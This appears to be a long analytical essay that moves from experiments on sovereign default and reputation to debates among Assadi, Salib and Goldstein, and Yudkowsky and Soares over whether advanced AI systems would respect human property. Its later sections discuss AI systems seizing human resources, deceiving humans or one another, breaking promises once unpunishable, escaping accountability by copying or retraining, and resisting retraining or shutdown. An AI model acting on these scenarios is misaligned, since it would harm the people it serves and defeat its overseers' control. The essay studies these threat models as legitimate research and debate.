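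The researcher also warns against comparing the two countries' figures, 23.3 and 12.6, because the translation or other national differences could account for the gap. South Koreans may, for example, see reputations as more general than Americans do. The gap would then reflect a difference between nations rather than between first-order and second-order beliefs. Asking both questions in both countries would settle this, but the researcher thought few people would believe a story in which Americans tortured North Korean agents.

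South Korea had also made its promise to the United States, so the Americans surveyed were citizens of the country it had let down. A survey of Canadians would have been a better test of Cole and Kehoe's argument, which is about outsiders.

### Why a mistaken fear can still deter

A government deciding whether to default cannot observe how its partners will react, so it must act on its second-order beliefs. In the repayment condition, *sᵢ* should therefore be the share of each dealing that the government expects to lose, which may differ from the share it would actually lose.

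In the earlier illustration, the government gains 100 by defaulting, and its other dealings are worth 270 in total. Suppose its partners would respond to a default by withdrawing 20% of that value, or 54. Default would then be profitable. But if the government expects to lose 45%, or about 122, it will repay. Nobody will then see how the partners would have reacted, so the government may never discover its mistake.

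The political scientist Shiping Tang calls a similar pattern among leaders the "cult of reputation". *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* summarises his claim that states constantly fear for their own reputations but do not judge other states by their past behaviour. If this is true, it is strange that the fear persists, because the officials who have it also assess other states. A finance minister who took little notice of a neighbour's default has some reason to think that the neighbour would take little notice of hers.

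A single well-publicised default could also show other governments that their fear is mistaken, if the defaulting government suffers little elsewhere. Lenders should therefore not rely heavily on that fear.

Voters may pass this fear on to their government, but only if they care about the breach. Chaudoin (2012) ran an experiment in which Americans learned that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Only those with no opinion on trade reacted clearly, while those who already supported or opposed free trade reacted weakly. Reactions to a default may also be weak, because it affects taxes and pensions, and many voters will have strong views about those.

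Voters may also want their government to repay for reasons unrelated to reputation. *Bottom-Up Sovereign Debt Preferences* finds that in Brazil and Italy, people's views on public debt are related to their views on private debt, partly because of their moral convictions, a motive closer to honour than to reputation.

### Whether a breach elsewhere reduces support for trade

Schweinberger (2022), in *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes*, surveyed 4,181 people in the United States and China about trade between the two countries. In one part of the study, each description of the other country covered its past conduct in several areas. Broken promises on military affairs and human rights reduced support for trade with it, while those on the environment and culture seemed to matter less.

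Downs and Jones's first condition, similar sources of cost, does not predict this very well. People may instead have reacted to how serious each breach was. That would fit the second condition better, since it concerns how much the state valued the promise it broke.

But a person can oppose trade with a country without expecting to be cheated. They might refuse to buy from a government that abuses its citizens because they disapprove of the abuse or want to make it stop. Schweinberger did find that broken trade promises made the other country seem less trustworthy. For the breaches outside trade, support could have fallen either because people distrusted the country or because they wanted to impose a linkage penalty.

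### Rivals and allies

Observers also judge the same breach differently depending on who commits it. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* describes a May 2024 experiment in which 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Half also read that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to a peaceful rise, for China, or to military restraint, for Japan. The build-up was the same in both versions, so any difference in responses should come from the broken commitment.

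The share of Americans who expected to believe China's future commitments was 18 percentage points lower among those who knew about its earlier commitment. For Japan it was 5 points lower, which narrowly missed statistical significance. On a more detailed four-point scale, trust fell significantly for both countries, by 0.40 for China and 0.16 for Japan. Respondents may have excused Japan because it is an ally, or because they thought a stronger Japan would make them safer.

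The results were much weaker on other measures. Participants also reported whether they supported the policy change, were willing to work with the government, and trusted the government and its citizens. Only three of the eight results were significant, and China did not suffer more than Japan on any of them. Some people evidently believed China less but were still willing to work with it, much as Britain was with Moscow in 1921.

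The main question was about future commitments in general, so we cannot tell whether people had only military ones in mind. Military breaches may also be a poor guide to defaults. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, argues that a state which breaks a security commitment signals a dangerous lack of restraint, so rivals arm themselves and form alliances against it. A government that stops paying its bonds does not usually frighten its neighbours in this way.

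### What people learn from conduct at home

Some inferences connect subjects that are much less related than prisoners and tariffs. In 1981 Ronald Reagan fired 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, and his national security adviser called this the administration's first foreign policy decision. In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) asked whether choices at home affect a leader's reputation for resolve, meaning willingness to use military force.

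In the experiment, 1,878 people read descriptions of leaders of Arcadia, a fictional country in a dispute with the United States over a shipping route. The descriptions randomly varied what the leader had done at home and in an earlier international crisis. The figures below show how much each choice raised the share of people who expected the leader to use force.

| What the leader had done | Increase in percentage points |
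| --- | --- |
| Fought in an earlier international crisis | 26 |
| Violently repressed protests | 24 |
| Taken power in a coup | 11 |
| Refused to compromise on a domestic policy | 7 |

Repressing protests and fighting in a crisis had statistically indistinguishable effects. In a smaller follow-up experiment that used China instead of Arcadia, domestic choices also mattered, but no single one mattered as much as a past crisis.

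Goldfien and colleagues explain the results with a model in which a leader's choice is informative if it involves harm like that of war, such as the deaths of protesters, and if the stakes are high enough for the leader. A weak leader might fight over something minor just to look tough, but one who could lose power tomorrow is probably not trying to impress foreigners.

The first condition is close to Downs and Jones's idea of similar costs. The second matters for debt because a small payment in a good year could be for show, especially if the government hopes to borrow again soon. Outsiders learn more about a government's priorities from whether it pays when its survival is at stake. But even a reliable government might default then, so they may still learn little about its reliability.

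Resolve is different from reliability. A leader who seizes foreign mines may seem more willing to fight but less likely to keep a contract. In follow-up questions, Goldfien and colleagues found preliminary evidence that nationalising private industry could affect a leader's reputation for resolve. They did not test whether it made people expect more broken promises. Their experiment therefore shows that people will generalise from one area to a very different one, but not that they do so about reliability.

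### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to test whether a debt default changes how far foreigners trust the government in other matters. Existing surveys about debt mostly ask what people want their own government to do. For example, in *Default Positions*, Nelson and Steinberg (2018) used several surveys to study why people in Argentina supported or opposed repaying debt. Their results may help to explain why governments default, but not what a foreign mining company or ally concludes afterwards.

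A useful experiment would tell some people that a government had defaulted, others that it had paid, and a third group nothing about its debts. Each group would estimate how likely the government was to keep its promises about a mine, a trade agreement and an alliance. This would supply the baselines that the prisoner experiment lacked. The researchers could also vary whether the government could have afforded to pay, and whether the unpaid creditors were from the respondent's country, the defaulting country or another country.

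Surveys on this question would benefit from including investors and diplomats as well as ordinary citizens. Goldfien and colleagues cite a review of 48 experiments run on both elites and the public. The effects on the two groups were statistically indistinguishable 88% of the time, and the exceptions came disproportionately from studies in which elites and the public had to guess each other's beliefs or behaviour. Public surveys may therefore be a fair guide to what officials would conclude from a default, but a worse guide to what a government fears others will conclude.

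## The argument that AI systems would honour human claims to keep trust among themselves

In an AI order, humans would be much like a state's bondholders, because no court could reliably enforce their claims. Some writers think AI systems would honour the claims anyway, because they would need secure property and reliable contracts with one another.

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He thought it mattered more for future robots to keep the law than to have the right values. He had just attended a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that the right values were essential. Hanson compares the problem to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for people they like, low prices and protection from theft. They don't need the locals to share their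 values. Once robots are far more capable than people, humans will also have little to offer except what they already own. Hanson expects them to live comfortably on that property if the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves.

The argument depends heavily on that last condition, and Hanson does not explain why robots would meet it. They could have one law for themselves and another, or none, for humans. *The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, gives a reason why they might not do this. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells AI laboratories simulated tasks for training their models.

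### Distrust and precedent

Assadi proposes letting AI systems earn wages and own property, so that they have something to lose if property law breaks down. He argues that they would then hesitate to seize human property, even if they could do it easily and had no more use for human labour.

His main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because taking everything would destroy confidence in property rights throughout the country. People in other states would fear being next and would work and invest less.

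Expropriating humans could worry other AI systems in two ways. First, they might distrust whoever took the property. Suppose an AI system owes some humans a share of its income and stops paying. Another AI system that was about to lend it computing power might decide it is unreliable and refuse. This is Cole and Kehoe's general reputation, with an AI lender in place of the mining company.

The other worry is precedent. Even if the lender learned nothing about the defaulter's character, it would learn that the strong can take from the weak and keep what they take. The lender has a reason to object if it might one day be weak itself.

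Distrust of a party and fear of the precedent it sets are separate worries, and either can arise without the other. If 49 states expropriated Alaska by constitutional amendment, they would not have broken any contract, and a bank might still trust them to repay their loans. But people in Idaho would have good reason to worry about the precedent. Conversely, if one AI system cheated a human and the others made it pay compensation, the others might distrust it afterwards, but the case would set no dangerous precedent.

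Assadi relies mainly on precedent. He describes secure property as a focal point, a rule that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it. On this view, AI systems would follow the rule for humans if they feared that breaking it would mean they could no longer count on it for themselves. They would not need to like humans, share their values or trade with them.

Assadi makes one clear appeal to the distrust that broken agreements cause, when he discusses American policy towards the Cherokees in Daniel Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He says that Thomas Jefferson persuaded them to take up modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth of the land they had used before. Andrew Jackson later broke the government's agreements with them and took their land. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it gave tribes further west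 good reason to refuse deals with the United States and fight instead.

This is a plausible case of a broken promise damaging trust, but those tribes were also at risk from the same policy. It does not show that anyone safe from removal trusted the United States less.

To show that property matters, Assadi cites the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. He says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their population. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation was not the only cause. Moreover, the Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, whereas seizing it from humans who no longer worked would not directly discourage production. The Russian case is therefore good evidence that an economy needs property rights, but much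 weaker evidence that everyone in it must have them.

### Why an AI system might fear being next

Filan similarly objects that an AI order might take property only from those who do no useful work. AI systems that still worked would then have no reason to fear losing theirs.

Assadi replies that the AI systems would not be useful for ever. He imagines three kinds of AI system, A, B and C, in order of increasing ability. The A systems have jobs now, but better ones will eventually replace them, and they will then live on their savings, as humans do. They would therefore oppose a rule that lets others take property from anyone who has stopped being useful.

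How strongly AI systems would oppose taking human property depends on how much they would gain from it. Suppose an AI system owns property worth 100, and its share of the property taken from humans would be worth 5, which it would use up at once. If the precedent raises its own chance of losing everything by more than 5 percentage points, it does better to leave humans alone. If its share were worth 50, the precedent would have to raise that chance by more than 50 points. On this argument, humans are safer if they own a small part of the world's wealth, because AI systems would then gain less by taking it.

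The danger may also be a long way off. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the earlier illustrations, losing 100 twenty periods from now matters as much as losing about 12 now. The precedent would then have to raise the chance of that loss by about 41 percentage points to outweigh an immediate gain of 5. An AI system that expected to stay useful for a long time, or did not care much about the distant future, might take the immediate gain.

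Some AI systems might never become obsolete, because they could upgrade themselves. Assadi responds that humans might be able to upgrade themselves too. But as Filan says, engineers could design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, whereas human brains did not evolve to be.

Assadi suggests that even if the most capable AI systems were sure that nobody could expropriate them, they would still have to worry about how less capable systems would react. If the most capable systems expropriated humans, the others might conclude that they were next and refuse to work for the same wages, in what he calls a general strike. In Filan's example, the most capable systems do 60% of the work and the others do 40%. The most capable could respond to a strike by seizing the strikers' computers and running more copies of themselves on them. Assadi thinks the strikers could threaten to destroy the computers first.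 He adds that small models might always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, so the most capable systems would have to build new ones anyway.

The argument therefore depends on more conditions than the Alaska example suggests. The best systems have little reason to worry about a strike unless the lesser systems see that their position resembles the humans', act together, and do work that the best systems cannot easily replace.

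Filan also points out that people do not seem to reason this way about animals. Humans may one day be at the mercy of more capable AI systems, and those who expect this could try to set a good example by not killing pigs. Few do, and Filan's impression is that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about this, whereas AI systems will always know that better ones are coming. He adds that animals do not respect such a norm themselves. The first reply has some force, but it does not explain the behaviour of people who have thought about it.

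Even if no AI system would normally gain by expropriating humans, one might do it by mistake or for unusual reasons. Filan suggests that each system might have a 0.5% chance of doing so, and that one breach would weaken the others' reasons to hold back. With 100 systems choosing independently, the chance of at least one breach would be about 39%. Assadi agrees this is worrying, but thinks AI systems might police one another to protect the system as a whole.

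The argument also would not necessarily protect everything humans own. Assadi points out that conquerors rarely take everything. The Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the royal family of Hyderabad kept its lands throughout British rule in India. His main example of a total expropriation that was rational for the conquerors is Tasmania, where the difference in technology was enormous and the two sides had never shared a system of property. He expects AI systems to develop within the human system, which should make a similar outcome less likely.

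But many conquerors took a great deal, and Assadi accepts that this could serve their interests. He thinks Jefferson's policy was economically rational, although it meant pressing tribes into giving up most of their land. AI systems might similarly respect human property in general while forcing humans to accept much less than they were owed, as a government does to its creditors when it restructures its debt.

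### Trade, law and reputation

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AI systems to have property and contract rights, but they expect these to protect humans in a different way. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they argue that under present law, humans and capable AI systems with different goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, although both would be better off at peace. An AI company has reason to shut down or retrain a system with the wrong goals, and the system has reason to resist.

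Contracts that courts will enforce could change this by letting the two sides trade. Humans might supply computing power in return for a cure for a disease, and then make further deals. A war would end this trade and destroy property. If the trade is valuable enough and likely to continue, both sides prefer peace.

Trade could continue even if AI systems were better than humans at every task. In another of Filan's interviews, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib gives the example of a tax lawyer who charges clients $2,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while a tax preparer would take an hour and charge $300. Doing it herself would cost her $1,000 in lost fees, so she saves $700 by hiring the slower preparer. Likewise, an AI system short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers and use its chips for something more valuable.

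The argument works only if humans do not use up resources that the AI system is short of. Humans do not need AI chips to live, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein write that a system short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They accept that the rights they propose will do little good if human comparative advantage runs out. Filan adds that wages might fall below what people need to live on, or explaining a task to a human might cost more than the work is worth.

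The prospect of trade ending could also lead to conflict while trade is still worthwhile. Salib says that if both sides can see roughly when trade will stop being worthwhile, they will expect a conflict at that point, and each will want to strike first.

Salib and Goldstein's argument is similar to Eaton and Gersovitz's account of why countries repay. The incentive it describes protects humans as long as AI systems want to keep dealing with them. Assadi's argument is closer to Cole and Kehoe's, because an AI system that harms humans loses something in its dealings with others. That incentive could still protect humans when they have nothing left to sell and would need protection most.

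Salib doubts how much reputation can do without law. When Filan suggested that reputation might work well enough for small, repeated trades with AI systems, Salib agreed that it does a lot in the ordinary economy. But he thinks it works best in small, close communities where the same people keep dealing with one another, and that elsewhere it builds on law. Someone who spends $6,000 on a home battery from an unknown seller on Amazon can check the seller's ratings, but can also sue if the battery never arrives. Salib and Goldstein expect an economy of advanced AI systems to be huge, complex and full of dealings between strangers.

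This is a problem for the argument from distrust. If an AI order had good courts for AI systems, a lender could recover its money even from a borrower that had robbed humans, so the lender would have less reason to care about the borrower's character. Without such courts, AI systems would depend more on reputation, but if Salib is right, reputation would not work well among strangers. In either case, AI systems might still fear being next. Courts that let the strong take human property might later let them take a weaker AI system's property too.

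### Whether one AI system could dominate

Both routes require many AI systems that need one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction, question this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a single AI system might make a breakthrough, overtake its rivals and control the world. Even if there were several at first, they might merge or build one successor to pursue a combination of their goals. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say this is certain, but they think it is likely enough that humans should not rely on AI systems needing property law.

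Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one system can do everything by itself, because it would have no partners whose trust it could lose and nobody stronger to fear. He thinks such a system is unlikely. A system could pull far ahead if AI software improved itself faster and faster. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, this depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1.

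Assadi thinks there may be an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent years, although the estimates are very noisy. But AI developers were also getting more chips and data during those years. If software suddenly began to improve itself, there would be no time to build many more chips, and AI systems would have to generate their own data. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at only 5–10%. This is a personal judgement, and the model's result depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well.

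In the interview, Assadi put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Much of the risk that would remain with property rights comes from the possibility that one system, or one well-coordinated group, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy.

A system could also stop needing others without taking over the world. Suppose that an AI system would gain 100 by taking human property and that, as in the earlier illustration, a system that loses a dealing for ever loses nine times its value per period. If its dealings with other AI systems are worth 30 a period, it has up to 270 to lose. If it learns to do most of that work itself, so that the dealings are worth only 10 a period, it has at most 90 to lose, and distrust could not deter it even if every other system refused to deal with it again.

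Counting AI systems is harder than counting states, because one system can run as many copies. Yudkowsky and Soares treat all copies that work towards the same end as one AI. A million copies of one model might therefore provide no more protection than a single system, since they would have little reason to fear one another. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, partly because a system that can easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have enough reason to keep the peace with humans.

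Both routes therefore require that AI systems have different goals and that no single system, or group acting as one, can manage without the others. Assadi expects this because AI abilities are uneven, so different systems and humans will work together for a long time. That would help to spread power at first, but would not stop one system from pulling ahead later.

### Whether AI systems would judge one another by past conduct

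A mining company looks at a government's record because it cannot directly check the finance minister's intentions. AI systems might have better evidence about one another. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could inspect each other's minds to check whether they are honest, or redesign themselves so that others can easily verify it. Two systems could also jointly build a third that both trusted to represent their interests. Humans could not take part in such deals, because they would not be skilled enough to tell a trustworthy design from a trick.

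If inspection worked perfectly, an AI lender could find out directly whether a borrower would repay AI systems, so it would learn nothing more from how the borrower had treated humans. But reputation would still matter if inspection were only fairly reliable.

In the mining company illustration, a default lowered the estimated chance that the state was reliable from 0.8 to 0.31. Suppose an AI lender starts with the same beliefs about a borrower, and inspection correctly classifies 99% of reliable systems and 99% of unreliable ones. If the borrower defaults on humans and then passes the inspection, the lender estimates the chance that it is reliable at about 0.98. If it passes without having defaulted, the estimate is just over 0.99, only about 2 percentage points higher.

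If inspection is right only 80% of the time, those figures are 0.64 and 0.94, so the default lowers the borrower's figure by 30 percentage points. This assumes that the inspection's mistakes are unrelated to the default. If systems that rob humans also tend to fool inspectors, lenders should give even more weight to a borrower's record.

Assadi doubts that inspection will work that well. Neural networks are opaque, even to themselves, and he thinks they are more like brains than like software that a mathematician can prove correct. One system could give another its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but the second might not be able to tell from them what the first would do. Even with better reasoning, two parties could also secretly disagree about their strengths or be unable to bind their future selves to a deal.

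Assadi responds separately to the idea of a jointly built enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot. He argues that one party might hide a back door in it during construction, which a less sophisticated party might be unable to find. He concludes that if AI systems still have to predict one another's behaviour from past behaviour, they will still have reason to protect property.

There is some evidence that today's AI agents are bad at spotting deception. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes tests based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the others. The deceivers won 70% of the games, whereas competent human players win about equally often on each side. The agents could judge one another only by what they said and did, so the result suggests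 that they cannot rely on conversation, but it leaves open whether they could learn something by inspecting each other's weights.

Filan points out that AI systems should be easier to study than people, because developers can record the training data and researchers can look at every artificial neuron. An AI system might also simulate a possible partner. Assadi agrees that this would be useful, and says he would like to test a potential business partner in a thousand simulated situations to see whether the partner would commit fraud. A simulation like that could show how an AI system treats other AI systems, so nobody would have to guess from how it treats humans.

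AI systems would also have a strong incentive to improve these methods, since two parties that can trust each other completely can make many more deals. Assadi's objection is convincing for networks that nobody can yet interpret, but it gives less reason to expect that they will stay uninterpretable. So any protection for humans that depends on AI systems being opaque might be temporary.

Good inspection would also weaken the argument from precedent. If AI systems could jointly build an enforcer that reliably protected every AI system's property, they could exclude humans without fearing that their own property would be taken next. Weaker systems that could not check the enforcer's design would still have reason to worry, because they would be relying on what the stronger ones told them.

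### Whether a breach would follow the system that committed it

A state that defaults remains the same state, and its creditors can still identify it. The Soviet government rejected the Tsar's debts, but foreign governments kept asking it to pay. An AI system might be able to copy itself, change its name or retrain itself, so others need a way to tell which system committed a breach and whether they are now dealing with that system.

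*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes several tools that could help. An agent instance is a model running for a particular user with its own memory, tools and history. Each instance could have an agent ID, a unique identifier like an aircraft's registration number. The ID could carry certificates in which an auditor or another party vouches for facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use. Identity binding would link the agent to a person or company that can be held accountable for what it does.

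An agent might try to avoid blame by dividing a harmful job among several sub-agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could link the sub-agents' actions to the agent that created them. The login tokens that agents use today cannot do this, because each works with only one service. But thieves could steal IDs, and an incompetent or corrupt auditor could issue false certificates.

An ID does not show how an agent has behaved, so others need a record of its conduct. Reid and colleagues report that identity registries and reputation systems for agents on the open internet are still largely immature. One early effort, Project NANDA at MIT, is building a registry with scores for accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could inflate or poison such scores, or collude to distort them, because the scores come from agents' reports about one another. They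 advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

That advice is sensible for a company today, but it would weaken the deterrent in an AI order. If AI systems already treated strangers as possible cheats, they would have little trust to withdraw after a breach, just as investors who already distrust a country may have little investment to cancel.

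Human victims would also have to get their complaints recorded. A large expropriation would be hard to hide, but an AI system could quietly underpay thousands of people. If the only reports came from other AI systems, which had lost nothing, the scores might not change. Chan and colleagues propose an incident-reporting system that humans could also use. This would make a breach visible, although AI systems would still have to decide whether it mattered to them.

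It is also unclear whether a copy should inherit the original's reputation. The IDs that Chan and colleagues propose belong to instances, partly because two instances of one model can have different users and behave differently. An observer should therefore ask what caused the breach. If the cause lies in the model's weights, every copy with the same weights is suspect, including those running elsewhere at the time. If the cause was one user's instruction, the observer should distrust that user and may have no reason to avoid the other copies. Brewster's Guantanamo example raises the same question about whom to blame.

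A shared reputation could be a much stronger deterrent. Suppose there are 20 copies of a system, and each has dealings worth 3 a period. If only the copy that takes human property loses others' trust, it loses at most 27 in total, far less than a gain of 100 from taking the property. If all 20 lose that trust, they could lose 540 between them. A copy that cares about the goals they share would then have good reason not to take the property, but one that cares only about its own success would ignore the others' losses.

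Retraining may really change a system, as a new government can change a country, but outsiders might not be able to tell. If they readily accept that it has changed, the system can escape the consequences of a breach. Suppose there is a 30% chance each period that retraining persuades others to treat a system as new. If a default ended all its dealings, worth 30 a period, until then, the system would lose only about 51, compared with 270 if others never forgot. It would therefore gain from a default worth 100.

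A system could also abandon its ID and return under a new one. Others can discourage this by trusting newcomers only with minor agreements at first, as Downs and Jones expect states to do with new governments. The system would then lose its good record along with its bad one. This would deter a system that expected to spend a long time rebuilding trust, but not one that could get by on what it had taken.

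Binding an agent to a person or company would make it harder for the agent to start again, because the owner would remain responsible. But this relies on human law, which humans might no longer be able to enforce in an AI order. AI systems would need their own reasons to maintain registries and to count breaches of human claims against an agent's record.

The argument from precedent does not depend on such records. If AI systems see that humans have lost their property and that nobody stopped it, they may fear the same treatment even if they can't tell who was responsible. But they would have to believe that whatever made humans a target could one day apply to them.

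## Whether AI systems could break faith with humans and keep it with one another

The arguments from distrust and from precedent both assume that AI systems would see the humans' position as somewhat like their own. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI system worrying that if it takes human property, another AI system will see it as a thief and refuse to work with it. They think this worry would be misplaced, because nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn thinks he is a thief.

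### The farmer and the hen

On this view, an AI system could violate human property rights and respect AI property rights without contradiction. Two AI systems could agree on what belongs to each of them without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to strongly prefer such an arrangement. They add that humans never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently did not respect the property of people from other cultures.

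The egg example is convincing because honest farmers take eggs as readily as dishonest ones do, so taking eggs isn't evidence that a farmer is dishonest. The hen's limited intelligence matters less than it seems. A dog can't sign a contract either, but many people would hesitate to leave their children with a man who had tortured one, because decent people rarely torture dogs.

The updating rule from the mining company example makes this precise. The numbers are again invented, and neither side in the debate uses them. Suppose an AI lender thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a borrower is reliable towards other AI systems, and then learns that it has defaulted on humans. If reliable and unreliable systems would both default on humans with probability 0.9, the chance that the borrower is reliable is now

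*(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.8*

The lender has learned nothing. If reliable systems would default on humans with probability 0.1, the figure would fall to 0.31, as it did for the mining company. So the two sides in effect disagree about how often an AI system that other AI systems can trust would cheat humans.

Whether AI systems could default on human claims and still trust one another could depend on what they expect reliable systems to do. If they expect reliable systems to honour human claims, a system that defaults will lose the others' trust, which gives reliable systems a reason to honour those claims. If they expect reliable systems to default, a system loses no trust by defaulting and has no reason to honour the claims. Either expectation could sustain itself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a world in which AI systems expect default, while Assadi hopes that they will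 develop in a world where they expect human claims to be honoured, and find that they would lose too much by leaving it.

Nobody promised the hen that she could keep her eggs, but an AI system might have signed a contract with a human bondholder, perhaps when it still needed the money. Other AI systems rely on signed contracts too, so seeing one broken might worry them more than seeing unowned resources taken.

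### Promises to those who can check them

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a young AI system that promises humans a share of the universe's resources if they let it grow into a superintelligence. They expect the system to break the promise, because it would have no human sense of honour and, once humans could no longer punish it, no practical reason to keep it.

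Their account of honour helps to explain why reputations spread among people. Keeping promises is useful when you will deal with the same people again, but a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than an instinct that switches on only when reputation is at stake. If that is right, someone who cheats a stranger probably has less of this distaste, and his friends have reason to be wary. An AI system that worked out separately what it would lose from each breach would have no such trait to reveal, so its partners would learn only that it had seen no reason to pay humans.

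Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI system that keeps faith only with other AI systems to a used-car salesman. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, so a buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if there is at least an 80% chance that the car works. The salesman is honest with mechanics, who can tell, and sells broken cars to anyone who looks gullible. An AI system might similarly keep its deals with those who can tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers. Humans could not tell, because they would have to predict how an AI system would make decisions after it had become far more capable.

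An AI lender would care about a borrower's record if it could inspect the borrower's mind only imperfectly. Similarly, a mechanic buying a car should care a great deal about how the salesman treats other customers if some faults are hard to find, though he wouldn't need to know this if he could check the car fully himself.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe programs that keep faith selectively. Researchers at their institute, MIRI, wrote programs that could read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One, called FairBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is different. A later program, PrudentBot, also exploits certain "suckers" but still cooperates with other programs that provably cooperate with it. It can cheat some partners without losing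 the cooperation of others, because its partners can tell from its code exactly when it will cheat.

This shows that an AI system could, without contradiction, be faithful to its equals and treacherous to everyone else. But AI systems may not be able to read one another well enough to behave this way, because it is much harder to prove things about a neural network than about a short program.

### Mice, ants and ice-cream sellers

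In a second thought experiment, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city where mice govern humans. By law, the mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the humans have to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power, although nobody could say when or how. Likewise, they do not expect humans to keep control of an economy full of far more capable AI systems.

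This argument is about power more than reputation. The human residents might trust one another and still agree to ignore the mice. But the city is an extreme case, because the mice own most of it. If the law had given the mice one granary, the humans would have had much less to gain by changing the law.

Assadi replies that humans, unlike animals, can make agreements. He borrows an argument from the writer Katja Grace, who thinks people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. A million ants could clean the insides of pipes if someone could explain the job and the reward. In his interview with Filan, he adds that people might even offer mosquitoes artificial blood to stop biting. AI systems can already talk to humans, so he does not think this barrier applies.

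Filan suggests that AI systems might coordinate in ways humans could not understand, just as an ant could not understand a job offer, perhaps by running accurate simulations of their partners. Assadi replies that a man who sells ice cream on a beach does not understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, and might not even after ten years of lessons, but Amazon does not take his property. Assadi concludes that people can take part in whatever level of commerce they understand, provided that both sides started in the same property system.

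The example is weaker than it looks, because the ice-cream seller has other protection. Courts that Amazon does not control would hear his case, and he can vote for the people who make the law. Amazon would have to leave him alone even if nobody else cared how it treated him. Under an AI order, humans might have neither independent courts nor a vote on who makes the law.

Communication makes a contract possible, but it does not give anyone a reason to keep it. For example, governments default on bondholders even when the two sides can communicate well.

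Experiments suggest that people and today's models can cooperate if they can talk. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot or another person. A single exchange of messages was enough to sustain cooperation with the chatbot, and once people could communicate, they cooperated with it at least as much as with a human. But *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that people and language models each develop shared conventions with their own kind and not with each other. Instructing a GPT-5 model to describe things briefly, as people do, made its messages shorter and more accurate, but participants still rated human partners more highly. Such difficulties might mean that dealing with humans takes more time and effort, which could discourage AI systems from making new agreements with them but is not much of a reason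 to break existing ones.

### Where AI systems might draw the line

Assadi's other reply is that every AI system may one day be obsolete too. He gave the same reply when Filan suggested that an AI order could take property only from those who do no useful work.

Filan asks what would happen if AI progress eventually stopped, so that the best systems had no successors to fear. Assadi thinks they might still become obsolete because tastes change. The systems best at making one fashionable bracelet may not be the best at making the next. He also suggests that some might want to retire after working hard, though he admits that few developers would build one to want this. Even a system that was safe from obsolescence might employ or trade with others that were not.

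All of these replies count against a rule that denies property to anyone who isn't useful. They count much less against a rule that denies it only to humans. An AI system has reason to fear the first rule because it might one day stop being useful, but it could support the second without fearing that the rule would ever apply to it, since it cannot become human.

American slavery is an uncomfortable precedent. For generations, American law protected white people's property and contracts while treating enslaved people as property. White people could still trust one another's contracts because the law singled out people by race, and few white people expected it to treat them the same way.

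Assadi gives several reasons to think that AI systems would not unite against humans. He says that most ways of dividing the world do not lead to war, and asks why a war would be between AI systems and humans rather than between mixed coalitions or, later, rival groups of AI systems. He also finds that the values of most current frontier models are closer to his own than the average person's are. He thinks denying AI systems rights would be the surest way to make the division between AI systems and humans matter, since slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing of free people.

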